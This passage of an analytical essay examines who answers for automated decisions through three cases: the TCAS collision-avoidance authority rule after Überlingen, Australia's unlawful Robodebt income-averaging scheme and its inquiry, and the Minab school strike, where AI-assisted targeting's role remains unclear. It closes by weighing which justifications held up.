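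Nobody had settled whether the air traffic controller or TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, had final authority. Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that the international rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. A warning had come in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines planes nearly collided after one captain followed a controller instead of TCAS.

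The investigators also found failures at Skyguide. For years its managers had tolerated one of the two night controllers resting while the other worked alone. That night the lone controller was covering two workstations and guiding a delayed flight to another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual warning that would have alerted him to the conflict, and the main telephone lines were down. German controllers who saw the danger tried to call him but could not get through.

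Skyguide initially blamed the Russian crew. After the accident report, it accepted responsibility and asked the families for forgiveness. By then, a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision had killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide, gave three of them suspended prison sentences and fined the fourth. It acquitted four others. A German court held Germany liable to the Russian airline because Germany had never validly handed control of the airspace to a Swiss company.

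In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the plane. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that plane away from the others affected. The controller therefore loses responsibility along with authority, which most of the hospital rules discussed earlier do not provide for.

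Anyone can check the justification for the new rule. The two planes' systems coordinate to give opposite instructions, and the controller's radar screen does not show what those instructions are. The coordination works only if both crews obey, so a pilot who decides case by case whether to trust the system makes it less useful to the other plane. This argument is harder to apply to hospitals, because a doctor who overrules a diagnostic system rarely endangers the patients of doctors who follow it.

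### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. Previously, when tax records did not match what someone had reported, staff investigated and could ask employers for pay records. Officials at the Department of Human Services designed the new scheme to avoid most of that work. People who had received benefits now had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they didn't, the computer spread their yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year.

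Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system would then show A$13,000 of undeclared income while she was on benefits. This could happen without any employee looking at her file and noticing that she had been unemployed.

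A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. Early advice to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, indicated that the law would have to change, but the 2015 cabinet proposal stated that no change was necessary and did not mention averaging. The commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. It rejected as untrue his claim that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. Morrison rejected the findings against him. The commission also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department, had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

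In public, officials maintained that the method of calculating debts was not new. A later minister, Stuart Robert, defended the debts with accuracy figures, and the commission found that he knew those figures could not be right. When the national ombudsman investigated in 2017, the departments tried to mislead him, and ministers then cited his report in the scheme's defence.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It had raised about A$1.7 billion in such debts against some 433,000 people. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after being pursued for debts by the department.

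The officials faced consequences much later. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former heads of the department, had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total, but the code's penalties did not apply to former employees. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the Royal Commission, then reversed that decision in February 2025 after its inspector criticised how it had handled the matter. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million in compensation on top of an earlier settlement.

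The Royal Commission also recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have them reviewed, and let independent experts examine the rules behind them. Those experts could have found this error without advanced technical knowledge, using only one payslip and a calendar.

### The school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

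Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, The Next Web reported in June.

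Both statements may be true, but neither explains why the school was on a target list. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. The military could use its records to answer that and to say who approved the target, how old the images were and what happened to the warnings. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI made the error, passed on someone else's, or had nothing to do with it.

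### Which justifications survived questioning

Utah's officials, Australia's ministers and Doctronic all cited figures to show that a system was accurate. The commission discredited Australia's figures once it could compare them with the department's own records. Doctronic's 99.2% was a real result, but for a task other than renewals. The later 91% was for renewals, and it justified continuing with physician review but not ending that review. The TCAS rule had the strongest justification, which depends less on past performance than on a mechanism that pilots, controllers and passengers can understand.

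Consulting experts was a poor defence when the public couldn't see their advice. Australian officials had asked lawyers and then kept their advice from cabinet. Utah's officials had asked medical reviewers, and nothing suggests that they hid a warning, but they asked the board to accept that the review had been rigorous without disclosing the reviewers' conclusions. The board's objections then led to changes that the reviewers had either not proposed or not persuaded the state to make. Publishing each reviewer's objections with the state's answers would have made the claim of rigour much stronger and taken very little effort.

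Specific limits on what the system may do held up better. Critics of the Utah pilot questioned particular drugs, and the state could respond by removing a drug or adding a test. Nobody had to trust the system's judgement about opioids, because it was not allowed to renew them. Safeguards that rely on equipment or staff are less dependable, since they can fail together. At Skyguide, the second controller, the visual warning and the telephone were all unavailable on the same night. A manager who counted them as three separate protections would have badly overestimated the planes' safety.

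Each of these institutions could point to a human in the process. Skyguide had a controller, but he was doing two people's work. The Australian department relied on benefit recipients to find its mistakes. In the Minab case, the claim that a human makes the final decision cannot be assessed without knowing what that human knew and how much time they had. Only Utah's claim clearly held up, because in phase one a physician approves each renewal before the patient gets the drug. When physicians stop doing this, the state will need a new answer to the board's letter.
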